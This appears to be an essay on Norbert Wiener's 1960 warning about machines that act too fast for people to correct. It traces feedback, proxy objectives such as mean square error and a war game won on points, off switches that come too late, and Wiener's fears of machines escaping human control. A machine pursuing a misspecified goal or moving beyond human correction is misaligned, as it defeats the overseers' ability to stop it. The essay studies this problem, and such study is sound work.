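# Norbert Wiener's warning about machines that act too fast to correct

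## Norbert Wiener, feedback and purposeful machines

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) warned about machines that work faster than people can follow. The article draws on ideas about feedback and purpose that he developed some twenty years earlier while trying to help gunners shoot down aircraft.

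Wiener earned his first degree at fourteen and a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at eighteen. At MIT he worked on the mathematics of random motion, such as the jitter of a speck of dust in water. He refused to do any more military research after the Second World War, but he was keen to do it in 1940. That summer he turned to computing machines and sent a list of recommendations to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Wiener (1948) recalled in *Cybernetics* that one recommendation was for the machine to make every logical decision between the entry of the data and the final result, with no person intervening. He wanted this because a slow human step would hold up all the fast electronic ones. The proposal led to no immediate project, but computers soon came to work this way, and in 1960 Wiener worried about the same arrangement he had asked for.

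### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, Wiener wrote to Bush again and offered his services. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, describes what followed. An anti-aircraft shell could take up to twenty seconds to reach its target, so a gunner had to aim at where the plane was going to be. Existing instruments calculated that position as if the plane would keep flying in a straight line. Wiener, working with the engineer Julian Bigelow, hoped to do better by studying how planes really move.

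Wiener had some reason to hope that he could predict a plane's next few seconds of flight from its recent path. A pilot who turns too sharply will black out or break up his aircraft, the controls take time to act, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training. Wiener's method multiplied the plane's position at each of the last ten seconds or so by a weight, then added up the results to estimate its position twenty seconds ahead. The weights came from the statistics of recorded flights, particularly how closely a plane's motion at one moment matches its motion a few seconds later.

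To find the best weights, Wiener needed a measure of how good a prediction was. The army wanted hits, but Wiener (1942) explained in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, his final report on the project, that hits are awkward to handle mathematically. He instead minimised the mean square error, which is the average over time of the squared distance between the predicted position and the true one. He was "well aware that this definition has serious faults". Squaring puts great weight on the widest misses, although he thought a shell that bursts a hundred yards from a plane is about as useless as one that bursts a mile away.

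Mean square error can favor a method that never hits its target. Suppose a steady method misses by 50 yards on each of two shots, while an erratic method misses by 10 yards and then by 200. The steady method looks far better, with a mean square error of 2,500 against 20,050. But Wiener counted a burst within 40 yards as a hit, so the erratic method hits once and the steady one never does. Mean square error is a proxy here, the usual word for a measurable goal that stands in for what people want but leaves part of it out.

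Wiener tested his method on two recorded flights from an army camp in North Carolina. He compared it with a much simpler rule, which extends a straight line from the plane's position ten seconds earlier through its present position. On the flight that had supplied the statistics for his weights, his method scored 43 hits and the simple rule 41. On the other flight, where he had to use the same weights, his method scored 48 and the simple rule 53. His mean square error seems to have been lower on both flights, but his method did not score more hits overall.

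Wiener attributed the lack of a clear advantage mainly to the shell's twenty-second flight, rather than to the proxy. The plane has ample opportunity to change course in that time, and no calculation at the moment of firing can allow for that. Two flights are also very little evidence. In a letter of January 1943, Wiener reported that a modified version had shown no clear advantage either, and said that any serious design would need tens of recorded flights and probably hundreds.

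Still, the work changed how he thought. According to Najafi and Galison, the device could predict only a couple of seconds ahead, but the officials who watched it found the result uncanny. The project also forced Wiener to describe people and equipment in the same terms. For his purposes, it didn't matter whether a plane rocked from side to side because of its design, its pilot or the wind. He treated the gunner on the ground as a component too, with a delay between seeing and acting. Wiener and Bigelow began to ask what a person is doing, in engineering terms, when he steers towards something.

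### Closed loops and open loops

Their answer was feedback, which means using information about the results of an action to adjust the next one. A heater on a timer has no feedback. It comes on at six and goes off at eight, even if someone leaves a window open and the room stays cold. Engineers call it open-loop control when a machine follows a course of action fixed in advance. A thermostat measures the temperature of the room, compares it with the temperature on the dial, and switches the heater on or off according to the difference. If the window is open, the heater runs for longer. This is closed-loop control, because the result of the heating affects whether the heater runs.

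Feedback control was not new in the 1940s. Pickering points out in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that steam engines had governors in the nineteenth century and that houses already had thermostats. Wiener's contribution was to generalise the idea as far as possible, including to animals and people. He observed that people picking up a pencil do not know which muscles they are using. They decide to pick it up, and their nervous system keeps reducing the distance between the hand and the pencil.

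A closed loop can also fail, often because of delay. If a thermostat hangs on the wall farthest from the heater, the room will be too hot before the thermostat registers any warmth. Wiener's own example was a ship's steering engine. With feedback, the engine pushes harder when there is extra friction on the rudder, so the rudder still reaches the position set by the wheel. But if the correction is too abrupt and arrives late, the rudder swings past that position. The next correction sends it even further past on the other side, and the swings grow until the mechanism breaks.

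Wiener and Bigelow took this picture to the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, then at Harvard Medical School, and asked whether any patients behave in the same way. He immediately said yes. People with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, may have a hand that is quiet at rest but swings more and more widely as it brings a glass to the mouth. In an opposite disorder, some patients with syphilis of the nervous system can no longer sense the position of their limbs. Such a patient cannot pick up a pencil without watching his hand, even though he still has the strength. So to stay in control, a person or machine needs both the power to act and timely information about the current situation.

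### Purpose without a mind

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) turned these observations into a general scheme. They proposed to study any object, living or not, only by what goes into it and what comes out. They defined behaviour as any change in the object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone.

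They divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks out its target qualifies because it is heading for a collision with a ship. A clock doesn't qualify because, although its maker had a purpose, its hands are not moving towards a final condition. A gun doesn't qualify either, because nothing in its operation depends on whether it hits anything.

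"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" further divides purposeful behaviour according to whether signals from the goal modify the action while it is going on. A cat chasing a mouse receives such signals all the time, and its behaviour is also predictive, because it runs towards the place where the mouse will be. A snake striking at a frog aims beforehand, and its behaviour is purposeful but without feedback, because the strike is so quick that a nerve impulse probably has no time to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. The example matters for Wiener's later warning because it shows that speed alone can turn a closed loop into an open one, even in an animal with eyes and a working brain.

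"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "teleology", the old word for explaining things by their ends, to mean purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback. Philosophers had come to distrust the word because it seemed to require a future event, the goal, to cause a present one. The new definition requires only ordinary causes. A homing torpedo, for example, responds to its present error, the gap between where it is heading and where the ship is.

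The definition also does not refer to wishes, beliefs or awareness. Someone can say that a torpedo's purpose is to hit a ship and mean only that it corrects its course toward the ship.

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, objected in 1950 that a definition this loose excludes nothing. He argued that it would let us say a clock that broke down at midnight on New Year's Eve had that as its goal. A brick that falls off a building and kills someone could also count as purposeful, as could a roulette wheel with a lead weight hidden in the rim. According to Najafi and Galison, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, accepted that the weighted wheel is purposeful but insisted that it is passive, while a guided missile is active. That concession is hard to reconcile with the 1943 scheme, in which only active behaviour could be purposeful.

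Taylor seems to be right about the broad definition, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had themselves admitted was too vague to mean much in practice. The narrower idea of control by error holds up much better, because one can test it by interfering. The brick's path stays the same if the pedestrian steps aside, but the torpedo turns if the ship does. Control by error may not capture everything people mean by "intention", but Wiener's warning requires only that a machine actually pursues a goal, and that this goal may differ from what its users want. In 1960 Wiener called this goal the purpose put into the machine.

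### Automation and learning machines around 1960

Wiener wrote that the machines of the nineteenth century had supplied only power, whereas the new ones had taken over some thinking and communication. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular book first published in 1950, he expected an abrupt end to the demand for purely repetitive factory labour, and thought that machines might take over some of the judgement even on large farms. TIME's *Science* pages reported in the early 1950s that many businessmen believed his "cybernetic revolution" had already begun.

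The machines that troubled him most were the ones that could learn. By a learning machine Wiener meant a machine that changes its own policy after examining its past results, and in the preface that he added to *Cybernetics* in 1961 he explained the idea with a program for playing checkers. The programmer picks out features of a position that seem to matter, such as the number of pieces on each side and how freely they can move. The program then gives every possible move a score:

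score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Here each f is the value of one feature after the move, and each w is that feature's weight. The program plays the move with the highest score. While the weights stay fixed, the machine is rigid in Wiener's sense, and an opponent who finds a trick that works against it can use that trick forever.

A learning machine periodically stops playing to review the record of earlier games. It counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0, looks for the weights that would best have matched those results, and resumes play with them. People still choose the features and define success, but they don't choose the resulting policy. Wiener regarded his anti-aircraft predictor as an early relative of such machines, since a computer could gather the statistics of past flights and set the predictor's weights by itself.

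Computers had modest abilities in 1960. The best example was the checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM, which by Wiener's account could beat Samuel after ten to twenty hours of play and training. Wiener put the chess programs of the day at the level of a fair amateur. Friends of his who worked on them expected master-level chess in ten to twenty-five years, but he declined to make that forecast himself. Other programs proved theorems in geometry or imitated simple kinds of inductive reasoning. Wiener's evidence about learning machines therefore came mostly from board games, where a bad policy leads at worst to a lost game, and he used it to draw a conclusion about factories and wars.

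Wiener argued that a machine may finish its work before people understand what it is doing, so even sound criticism would come too late to prevent the harm. If people cannot intervene effectively once the machine has started, he argued, they should make sure beforehand that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want.

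## The argument of the 1960 article, step by step

"Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" takes up less than four pages of *Science* for 6 May 1960. Wiener adapted it from a lecture that he gave in Chicago on 27 December 1959, to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science concerned with human welfare. He moves from checkers to Lord Nelson, Roman slavery and a ghost story, and he never lists his premises. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

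1. Machines can exceed some of the limits of the people who design them (first page).
2. People may be able to understand any machine eventually and still not understand it in time (first page).
3. So their criticism may come too late to prevent harm (first page, with the example of a car and a wall).
4. People control things by feedback, so they need information about what a machine is doing as well as the power to change its course (third page, with the example of a nervous disease).
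5. The purpose that people give a machine may be only an imitation of the one they have (third and fourth pages, with a war game, a bottle factory and several tales of magic).
6. Therefore, where a machine acts too fast for people to step in and nobody can undo the result, they must get the purpose right before they start it (fourth page).

### Originality and control

Wiener begins with the belief, which he attributes to the man in the street, that machines cannot be original because nothing comes out of a machine except what someone put in. People often take this to mean that a man-made machine must stay under human control, so that someone can step in and change its policy at any time. On that basis, he says, they dismissed the prediction by Samuel Butler, the nineteenth-century English writer, that machines might take over the control of mankind.

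But the claim about control doesn't follow from the claim about originality. A machine with no originality can still escape its maker's control if it works quickly enough. Wiener seems to have seen this, since he says that machines often outperform people at a task without exceeding human intelligence in any way. Yet he spends much of the article defending the claim about originality. His main evidence is that checkers programs had learned to beat the people who wrote them, and he concludes that they escape "the completely effective control of the man who has made them". That seems too quick, because a programmer who is losing at checkers and can't foresee the moves can still unplug the machine. Wiener needs his other premises to get from unforeseeable moves to a loss of control.

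Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM checkers program, rejected even Wiener's claim about originality that September in *Science*. Today in Science History reproduces the passage in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. If Samuel was right, Wiener's opening premise is false, but his argument about time is unaffected because it also applies to unoriginal machines.

### Understanding that comes too late

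Wiener concedes that people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But he argues that this understanding may come too late, because it could take as long as the machine takes to do its work, or even years or generations.

The concession makes Wiener's argument harder to dismiss, because anyone who replies that engineers can inspect every step of a program is agreeing with him. Suppose a machine does a job in one second and an engineer needs a week to work out how. The engineer can understand what the machine did, but the criticism can only affect the next job. That is often good enough, because there will be a next job and the engineer can do better. Late criticism is useless only when the first run does damage that nobody can repair, so Wiener's argument already relies on irrevocable harm three pages before he mentions it.

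Wiener gives the example of a driver who sees a wall ahead. The car may hit the wall before the driver can react and stop it. This can happen even though the car has no intelligence, the driver understands the danger and the brakes work, because seeing and braking take too long.

The example compares two lengths of time, which Wiener does not name. The correction time is how long people need to notice a problem, understand it and act on it. The correction window is the time from the start of a harmful course until nobody can undo it. If the driver needs a second and a half and the wall is one second away, the car hits it even if the driver has good intentions.

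Wiener says that to prevent disasters, our understanding of our machines should in general develop *pari passu* (at an equal pace) with their performance. "Performance" may mean carrying out a particular job, in which case people have to follow the machine while it runs. This is very hard, since people often use a machine precisely because it works faster than they can follow. "Performance" may instead mean how capable machines are in general, in which case people should understand today's machines before they build much better ones. The word "develop" suggests the second reading, while the car in the next lines suggests the first. On either reading, people could comply by learning faster or by holding the machines back, and Wiener does not say here which he prefers.

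### Levels of policy

Wiener uses games to explain why understanding can lag even though somebody wrote the program. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of games, each player chooses the best move against the opponent's best reply, and so on to the end. This works for ticktacktoe, where a player can consider every possibility. In checkers nobody can carry the calculation through, and Wiener doubts that it would give the best policy against an opponent who has limits too. He argues that Nelson could attack boldly because he knew from past battles how inexperienced the continental navies were. If Nelson had assumed a perfect enemy, he would have fought a long, indecisive war and might have lost it.

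Good play therefore depends on judgements about the record, which Wiener arranges in levels. At the lowest level, a player uses a settled policy to pick moves. One level up, the player studies many past games to decide which policy to use. Above that, the player decides how much weight to give older games, since they may be of little use once chess theory has changed. Sometimes an old style is worth reviving because opponents have adapted to the current one. Each level requires a much longer record than the one below it.

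In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a later book, Wiener gives sample weights for a checkers program. The program might weigh command, mobility and number of pieces in the ratio 9:4:4, then change this to 10:3:2 after a review of past games. Suppose that one move gains only three points for pieces, while another gains only one point for command. Under the old weights, the moves score 3 × 4 = 12 and 1 × 9 = 9, so the program chooses the pieces. Under the new weights, they score 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × 10 = 10, so it chooses the better position.

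The new weights came from the games, so the programmer will not find the reason for this move in anything he wrote. To explain the weights, he has to go back through those games, and the next review may change the weights again before he finishes. If the machine also selected which games to count, he would need to find out why it left out the others.

Wiener calls this kind of work "the programming of programming". He concludes that it deprives designers and operators of an effective understanding of many of the machine's steps, and of what its "real tactical intentions" may be. This looks exaggerated for a machine with three weights, since the programmer could work out both scores by hand. It is more convincing for a machine with many features that acts many times a second, because the programmer could still check any one action but not all of them while the machine was running.

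Wiener says the levels correspond "in a certain way" to the logical types of the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. In *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Russell (1918) explained that the class of all teaspoons is not itself a teaspoon, and that a class is not a thing in the same sense as its members are. If it were, a world of three things would contain eleven, the original three plus the eight possible selections from them, counting the selection of none. Worse, one could ask whether the class of all classes that are not members of themselves is a member of itself, and either answer would imply its opposite. Russell's solution was that the question has no meaning.

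Wiener took from Russell the picture of a ladder, with moves at the bottom, then policies for choosing moves, then policies for choosing policies. He argued that looking for the best policy at all levels at once is futile, and compared this to the puzzle of the barber who shaves everyone who does not shave himself, and nobody else. The comparison doesn't really work, because someone who considers higher and higher levels of policy never finishes but doesn't fall into a contradiction. Russell also regarded the barber as an invalid version of his paradox, one that somebody had suggested to him, and thought it fairly easy to solve. Wiener's better reason for stopping is that every level needs a longer record of games, and at some point there are no more games to study.

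Wiener saw no definite limit to the number of levels that engineers could build into a machine. He thought that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better, although that level might keep moving up. But people could remain better at the highest level and still not know what the machine was doing at the lower ones.

Wiener's comparison with slavery concerns the same loss of understanding. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were obedient but also intelligent enough to help them, and Wiener writes, "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagines a Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman, and supposes that the slave must often have directed his master. The Roman has all the time he wants, but he can't judge advice he doesn't understand.

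Wiener says that the catastrophe Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines operate at a higher level. The comparison with a slave and his master supports only part of this claim. A less able supervisor will probably struggle to control a more able subordinate. But a slave also has wishes of his own and good reason to resent his master, whereas the machines Wiener describes have only the goals people gave them. If such a machine does something terrible, the cause must be the goal or how the machine pursues it.

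### Power without information

Wiener argues that it is not enough for the people in charge to have a working switch, because "human action is a feedback action" and people can't correct a course they know nothing about.

Wiener returns here to patients with locomotor ataxia, who can no longer sense the position of their limbs. Such a patient will fall if he tries to stand, and Wiener says that losing this sense can be as great a loss as paralysis. By the same reasoning, an operator who has an off switch but doesn't know when to use it may be no better off than one without a switch. Wiener writes that when a machine handles its incoming data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

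The sorcerer's apprentice has the opposite problem. He enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away, and it has nearly drowned him by the time the master returns. The boy knows there is too much water, but he doesn't know the charm that stops the broom. Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to look for it in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it. The correction time therefore includes the time it takes to find a remedy, even one that already exists.

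Wiener's most ordinary example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machinery doesn't learn, its output is easy to observe, and the owner could shut it down at any time, but he lacks the information about his customers that he needs to decide when to stop.

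When Wiener calls a machine fast, he must mean fast compared with how quickly the relevant information arrives. Even a slow machine can be too fast to correct if that information takes half a year to arrive. The factory example also shows that people can watch a machine closely and still miss the harm it does, because the harm occurs elsewhere.

### The purpose and its imitation

Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would come to program "the pushing of the button" in a nuclear war, and he believed simpler automata were probably already in use in that field. But a learning machine needs a record to learn from, and enough nuclear wars to provide one would probably have wiped out humanity. Weapons were also changing so quickly that the record would be out of date by the time it was long enough. Programmers would have to use a war game instead, as officers do in their training,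 and somebody would have to write rules for deciding who won.

Wiener warns that if those rules differ from what people actually want for their country, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything they care about, including national survival. Suppose the rules award ten points for each enemy base destroyed and deduct one for each city lost at home. A plan that destroys twelve bases and loses thirty cities scores 90, while one that destroys eight bases and loses no cities scores 80. A machine that picks the first plan is working correctly, and a machine that learned better would find such plans more reliably.

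Wiener then turns to stories in which magic carries out requests literally, and retells *The Monkey's Paw*, by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. A father wishes on a dried paw for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The father wishes his son back, hears knocking at the door, and uses his last wish to send the ghost away. Jacobs's original never gives the words of this last wish. In it, the son himself suggests the £200, and the story opens with a chess game that the father loses after noticing a fatal mistake too late.

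The father still has two wishes left when he learns what has happened, so he can still act. But his son died before the father knew that anything was wrong, and the second wish makes matters worse. Unlike the bottle factory example, the story shows that people who try to repair the damage with the same tool may run into the same misunderstanding.

The monkey's paw is not an ideal example of literal-mindedness. In the story, a holy man put the spell on it to show that people who interfere with fate do so to their sorrow, so he intended it to harm them. A merely literal spell could have produced the £200 harmlessly, for example by dropping it from the sky onto the father's head, as the son jokes it might. Wiener's other example, the genie in the *Arabian Nights*, isn't literal-minded either, because he understands the fisherman who frees him but has vowed to kill him.

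Wiener says that we should expect disastrous results wherever two agencies that are "essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose. In the next sentence he says only that the results will be "unsatisfactory" if the two have not fully communicated the purpose. Many misunderstandings are unsatisfactory without being disastrous, so the argument is missing a step to explain why a machine with a slightly wrong goal would do terrible harm rather than something a bit useless.

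Wiener's examples suggest an answer, although he doesn't spell it out. In the war game, the machine can get more points by giving up cities. In the factory, the program can get more bottles by using up the owner's money. In both cases, the stated goal leaves out something valuable that the machine can sacrifice to meet it more fully. When there is nothing like that to sacrifice, a wrong goal may do little damage.

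### The sentence, clause by clause

Wiener follows these stories with the sentence that people remember. It has the form "if this, because of that, then we had better do the following", and each part affects his claim.

Wiener's warning begins with people who use "a mechanical agency" for their own purposes, a term that covers the bottle factory as well as learning machines. He then limits the warning to machines "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". Some later quotations change "efficiently" to "effectively". A switch that people press too late presumably does not count as efficient interference. Because the limit applies only "once we have started it", people can still test the machine beforehand or decide not to start it.

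Wiener argues that people may be unable to intervene because the machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the information they need before it is over. He runs speed and irrevocability together, but speed keeps people from getting the information in time, while irrevocability keeps them from fixing the result afterwards. His warning applies when both are present. A chess program may move in an instant, but its owner can start another game. A new reservoir may destroy a valley for good, but if it takes two years to fill, people have that long to object.

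When a machine acts too fast for people to correct it, Wiener concludes, we had better be "quite sure" that the purpose put into it is the one we really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". In other cases a wrong purpose is less dangerous, because people can find the mistake and correct it, but he does not say it is acceptable.

The examples meet these conditions to different degrees:

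| Example | Power to act | Information in time | Wrong purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and wall | Yes, the brakes work | No | No |
| War game | None after launch | Probably not | Yes |
| Clever slave | Yes, in law | No, the master can't judge the advice | The slave has his own |
| Locomotor ataxia | Yes, the muscles work | No | No |
| Sorcerer's apprentice | Only with the right charm | Yes | Yes, the order has no limit |
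| Bottle factory | Yes | No, six months late | Yes |
| Monkey's paw | Yes, two more wishes | No, the son is already dead | Yes |

The driver didn't want to hit the wall and the patient didn't want to fall, so being sure of their purpose would not have helped them. Wiener's conclusion is therefore only a partial remedy for late correction, because a machine with exactly the right purpose may still break down or choose a bad way of achieving it.

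Only the war game, the factory and the monkey's paw combine a wrong purpose with late information. Wiener presents the first two as possibilities, and the third is fiction. His evidence that machines surprise their makers came from real programs, but those programs played games whose rules settle who has won, so they could not show what happens when someone writes down the wrong goal. The article doesn't mention a real example from his own work, the anti-aircraft predictor, in which he minimised the mean square error although the army wanted hits.

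*The Virtuous Machine* (2018) quotes the sentence as an early account of the value alignment problem, the difficulty of matching an autonomous machine's goals to human values that are hard to put into words. That is a fair reading of the end of the sentence, but Wiener's warning is narrower than the modern problem because he applies it to cases where people cannot intervene.

### Other ways out

Wiener's claim is conditional, so people can also avoid the danger by changing the conditions. They can slow the machine down, which gives them more time to intervene. They can get better information to the people in charge, who can then correct the machine sooner. Or they can keep the action reversible, so that a mistake does less harm.

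All three would help the owner of the bottle factory. He could limit production to what his warehouse holds, collect sales figures every week, or arrange to melt down unsold bottles and reuse the glass. If the factory makes 1,000 surplus bottles a day and the news takes six months to reach him, he has about 180,000 bottles he can't sell. If it takes a week, he has 7,000. The program still has the wrong purpose, but the mistake now causes only an ordinary business loss.

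The example suggests that the more damage a machine can do before people correct it, the surer they need to be. People can usually interfere to some degree, though Wiener's sentence makes it sound as though they either can or can't. In a nuclear war few options remain, because nobody can undo the destruction of a city, and a commander who delays may lose the weapons he was going to fire. The surest way to avoid the problem in that case is not to give the decision to a machine.

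Each alternative also has a drawback. People often choose a machine for its speed, as Wiener did in his 1940 proposal for a computer, and slowing it down reduces that advantage. More information helps only if somebody knows which information to collect, and the bottle factory's owner may have had excellent figures on production. Wiener never lists these alternatives. He comes closest to suggesting better information when he says that understanding should keep pace with performance, and closest to suggesting slowing down at the end of the article, where he is no longer talking about machines.

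### Science as the slow process

Under the heading "Time Scales", Wiener says that one of the chief dangers of learning machines is that they and people operate at such different speeds that the two do not work together properly. He adds that the same kind of problem arises whichever of the two is faster. He then considers a case where the human is faster, that of an individual scientist taking part in the development of science.

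Wiener describes science as a process of control and communication through which people come to understand and control matter over the long term. He says fifty years in this process are like a day in one person's life, so a scientist can see only a small part of it. The scientist may believe that his work serves human ends, but he needs to keep re-examining that belief and can do so only in part, because many of the consequences will come after his death.

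As in the bottle factory, but over a much longer period, the person who acts does not get the information in time to change what he does. But Wiener draws a different lesson here. He asks scientists to keep re-evaluating what they are doing and to use their full imagination to examine where new powers may lead. He does not tell them to be quite sure of their purpose before they start, presumably because nobody could be. He also rejects the "naive assumption" that it is always better to use such powers as fast as possible. He says a scientist may believe that incomplete knowledge is better than none and still not be justified in rushing to apply it.

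Wiener calls the problems of man and machine "quasi-moral" and the question about science "much more directly moral". He doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps he thought an owner who misunderstands his machine has made a mistake, while a scientist who doesn't care where his work leads has done something wrong.

### How to be sure of a purpose

The article's biggest gap is that Wiener gives no method for becoming quite sure of a purpose. People normally discover that they have asked for the wrong thing when they see the results, as the father in the story did when he heard from the man at the door. But Wiener demands this certainty in cases where the results come too late to be of use, which is when it is hardest to get.

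Testing the machine first would help in some cases. But if the factory's owner ran the program for a week, the trial might look like a complete success, since the bottles would be selling well and the warehouse would still be half empty. For nuclear war, the only available trial is another game whose rules somebody has to write, so the original problem comes back.

Wiener also writes as though there were one purpose that "we" really desire. A factory owner may know roughly what he wants, but a country deciding what counts as victory contains millions of people who disagree, many of whom have never thought about how many cities they would give up, or for what. People would have to settle what the right purpose is before they could check that the machine has it, and Wiener doesn't explain in the article how they could settle it.

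Wiener returned to the gap in *God and Golem, Inc.* He wrote that people usually get what they want by comparing their progress with their expectations along the way, so that they can turn back before it is too late. He added that he would very much hate to ride in the first automatic car unless it had a handle that let him take over. This is a sensible way to keep control after the machine has started, but it doesn't help anyone choose the right purpose beforehand.

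Wiener suggested that programmers could write the country's survival into the definition of victory. That would deal with the worst outcome of the war game, because he had already thought of it. He was less hopeful about dangers nobody had foreseen. He made this point about failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. He wrote that engineers can design one for a danger they understand, but that it has very little value against a danger they have not yet recognised. The same is true of a list of everything people want a machine to protect.

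## How Wiener's warnings changed between 1947 and 1964

Wiener presented his 1960 article as a review of automatic machines and their effects on society, some thirteen years after he wrote *Cybernetics*. He had issued warnings throughout that time, but few of the early ones concerned machines that act too fast. He worried first about weapons and then about jobs, and he blamed generals, businessmen and other engineers much more often than he blamed machines.

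### Weapons and jobs, 1947–1949

In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published a letter from Wiener under the title "A Scientist Rebels". A guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company had asked him for a copy of a paper Wiener wrote for the government during the war. Wiener refused and wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information is not necessarily innocent. In his view, guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would do nothing to protect American ones. He did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

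The missiles in this letter are dangerous because they work as their owners intend. Wiener blamed the military and scientists who end up giving unlimited powers to the people they trust least. He admitted that refusing to send the paper was only a protest, since the company could get it from the government with enough effort.

Wiener soon took the same view of his whole field. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an excerpt from the introduction to *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) argued that nobody could suppress the new techniques. If scrupulous scientists dropped the work, "the most irresponsible and most venal" engineers would continue it. The best he could suggest was to explain the work to the public and to keep his own research in fields far from war, such as physiology.

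Unemployment was the danger he described at most length in that introduction. A fast computer could act as a factory's central nervous system, taking readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells and controlling motors. He argued that such a machine has most of the economic properties of a slave, so anyone who competes with it for work has to accept a slave's terms. No labourer can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. Wiener expected computers to undercut people who do routine mental work in the same way, until the average person "has nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

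He wrote that this made Samuel Butler's idea of machines dominating mankind an immediate problem, but the domination he described works through the labour market. He thought the machines might even do good by taking over disagreeable work, and he blamed a society that judged them only by the money they saved. He also feared that cybernetics would help concentrate power in the hands of unscrupulous people, and saw only "a very slight hope" that a better understanding of society would make up for it.

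Wiener tried to warn the unions. One or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large American union federation, listened with sympathy but could take the matter no further. He thought union officials knew a lot about wages and working conditions but were unprepared for questions about whether labour would survive at all. He persisted, and in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949) he told the head of the car workers' union that he had repeatedly tried to get in touch because he thought the social consequences of automatic machinery were so great.

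In the same year *The New York Times* asked Wiener for an essay on what the coming machine age would be like, but it never ran the piece. According to John Markoff, the Sunday editor wanted a rewrite, and then the paper wanted the first draft back so that it could combine the two. Wiener was in Mexico by then, decided that getting the draft out of his office was too much trouble, and gave up. A scholar came across the second draft in the MIT archives in December 2012, and the newspaper printed excerpts in 2013, along with Markoff's account.

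Part of the essay repeats Wiener's argument about jobs, and he now predicted "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories went on valuing people as they did. The excerpts that Markoff published also describe two dangers that come from how the machines work. One is that they will do what people ask for, not what people ought to ask for. Wiener illustrated this with the story of the monkey's paw, eleven years before he retold it in *Science*. The other comes from machines that learn, because engineers could let a machine's own performance alter its "taping", or program. He warned that any independence people give such a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", and that nobody has reason to expect the genie to be well disposed once it is out of the bottle.

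These warnings are nearly opposite, because the first machine follows its instructions too exactly and the second may not follow them at all. Wiener took some years to reconcile them.

### The genie and the machine for governing

*The Human Use of Human Beings* came out in 1950, and a revised edition followed in 1954. Steve Heims, who introduced a later reprint, explains that Wiener meant the first edition as a protest against organisations in which all orders come from above and none return. The revised edition is less political, but in it Wiener still expected a slump that would make the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". He blamed industrialists, who he thought would take quick profits and get out before the crash. He expected the new machines to take ten to twenty years to become established, or less than five if a major war made labour scarce. Two large meetings with managers since the first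 edition had made him somewhat less pessimistic.

He also spoke at a management society's dinner in Manhattan in the early 1950s. According to TIME's *Come the Revolution*, he gave his "standard warning" that automatic factories might come into use too quickly. Here he was worried about the speed of adoption. If a factory replaces its workers in one year and they need ten years to find other trades, they are harmed even if everyone understands the machines.

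In the 1954 text, Wiener treated the speed of the machines as a reason to take people out of the process. Computers had become so fast, he wrote, that nobody could usefully intervene while they worked. For chemical works and other plants where an emergency would be serious and costly, he recommended that engineers program the response in advance instead of leaving it to "the excited judgment of somebody on the spot". This is sensible where engineers can list the possible emergencies, but it does not help with the ones they fail to foresee. Wiener raised the same objection to failsafe devices ten years later.

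Chess machines worried Wiener more than automatic factories did. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had suggested that chess machines might lead to machines that evaluate military situations and choose the best move, and Wiener thought this an imminent danger. He also explained one way a learning machine could go wrong. The designer can permanently fix some features of its behaviour, which Wiener called constraints, and leave others as preferences that experience may change. If the rules of chess are not among the constraints, a chess machine may turn without notice into "a machine doing a totally different task". Fixing the rules as constraints still allows the machine to learn tactics.

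Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, had gone much further than Shannon. Reviewing *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948, he imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. It would collect figures on production, markets and opinion, and calculate the most likely course of events. The state would then be the best-informed player in every human game, and could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation.

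Wiener replied that such a machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to gain control over humanity by itself. He thought the real danger was that some person or group would use it to control everyone else. Leaders might not even need the machine if their political techniques were as narrow as a machine's and as indifferent to what people might become. He believed that the United States and the Soviet Union had nearly reached this point, with planners who treated the world conflict as a game to calculate.

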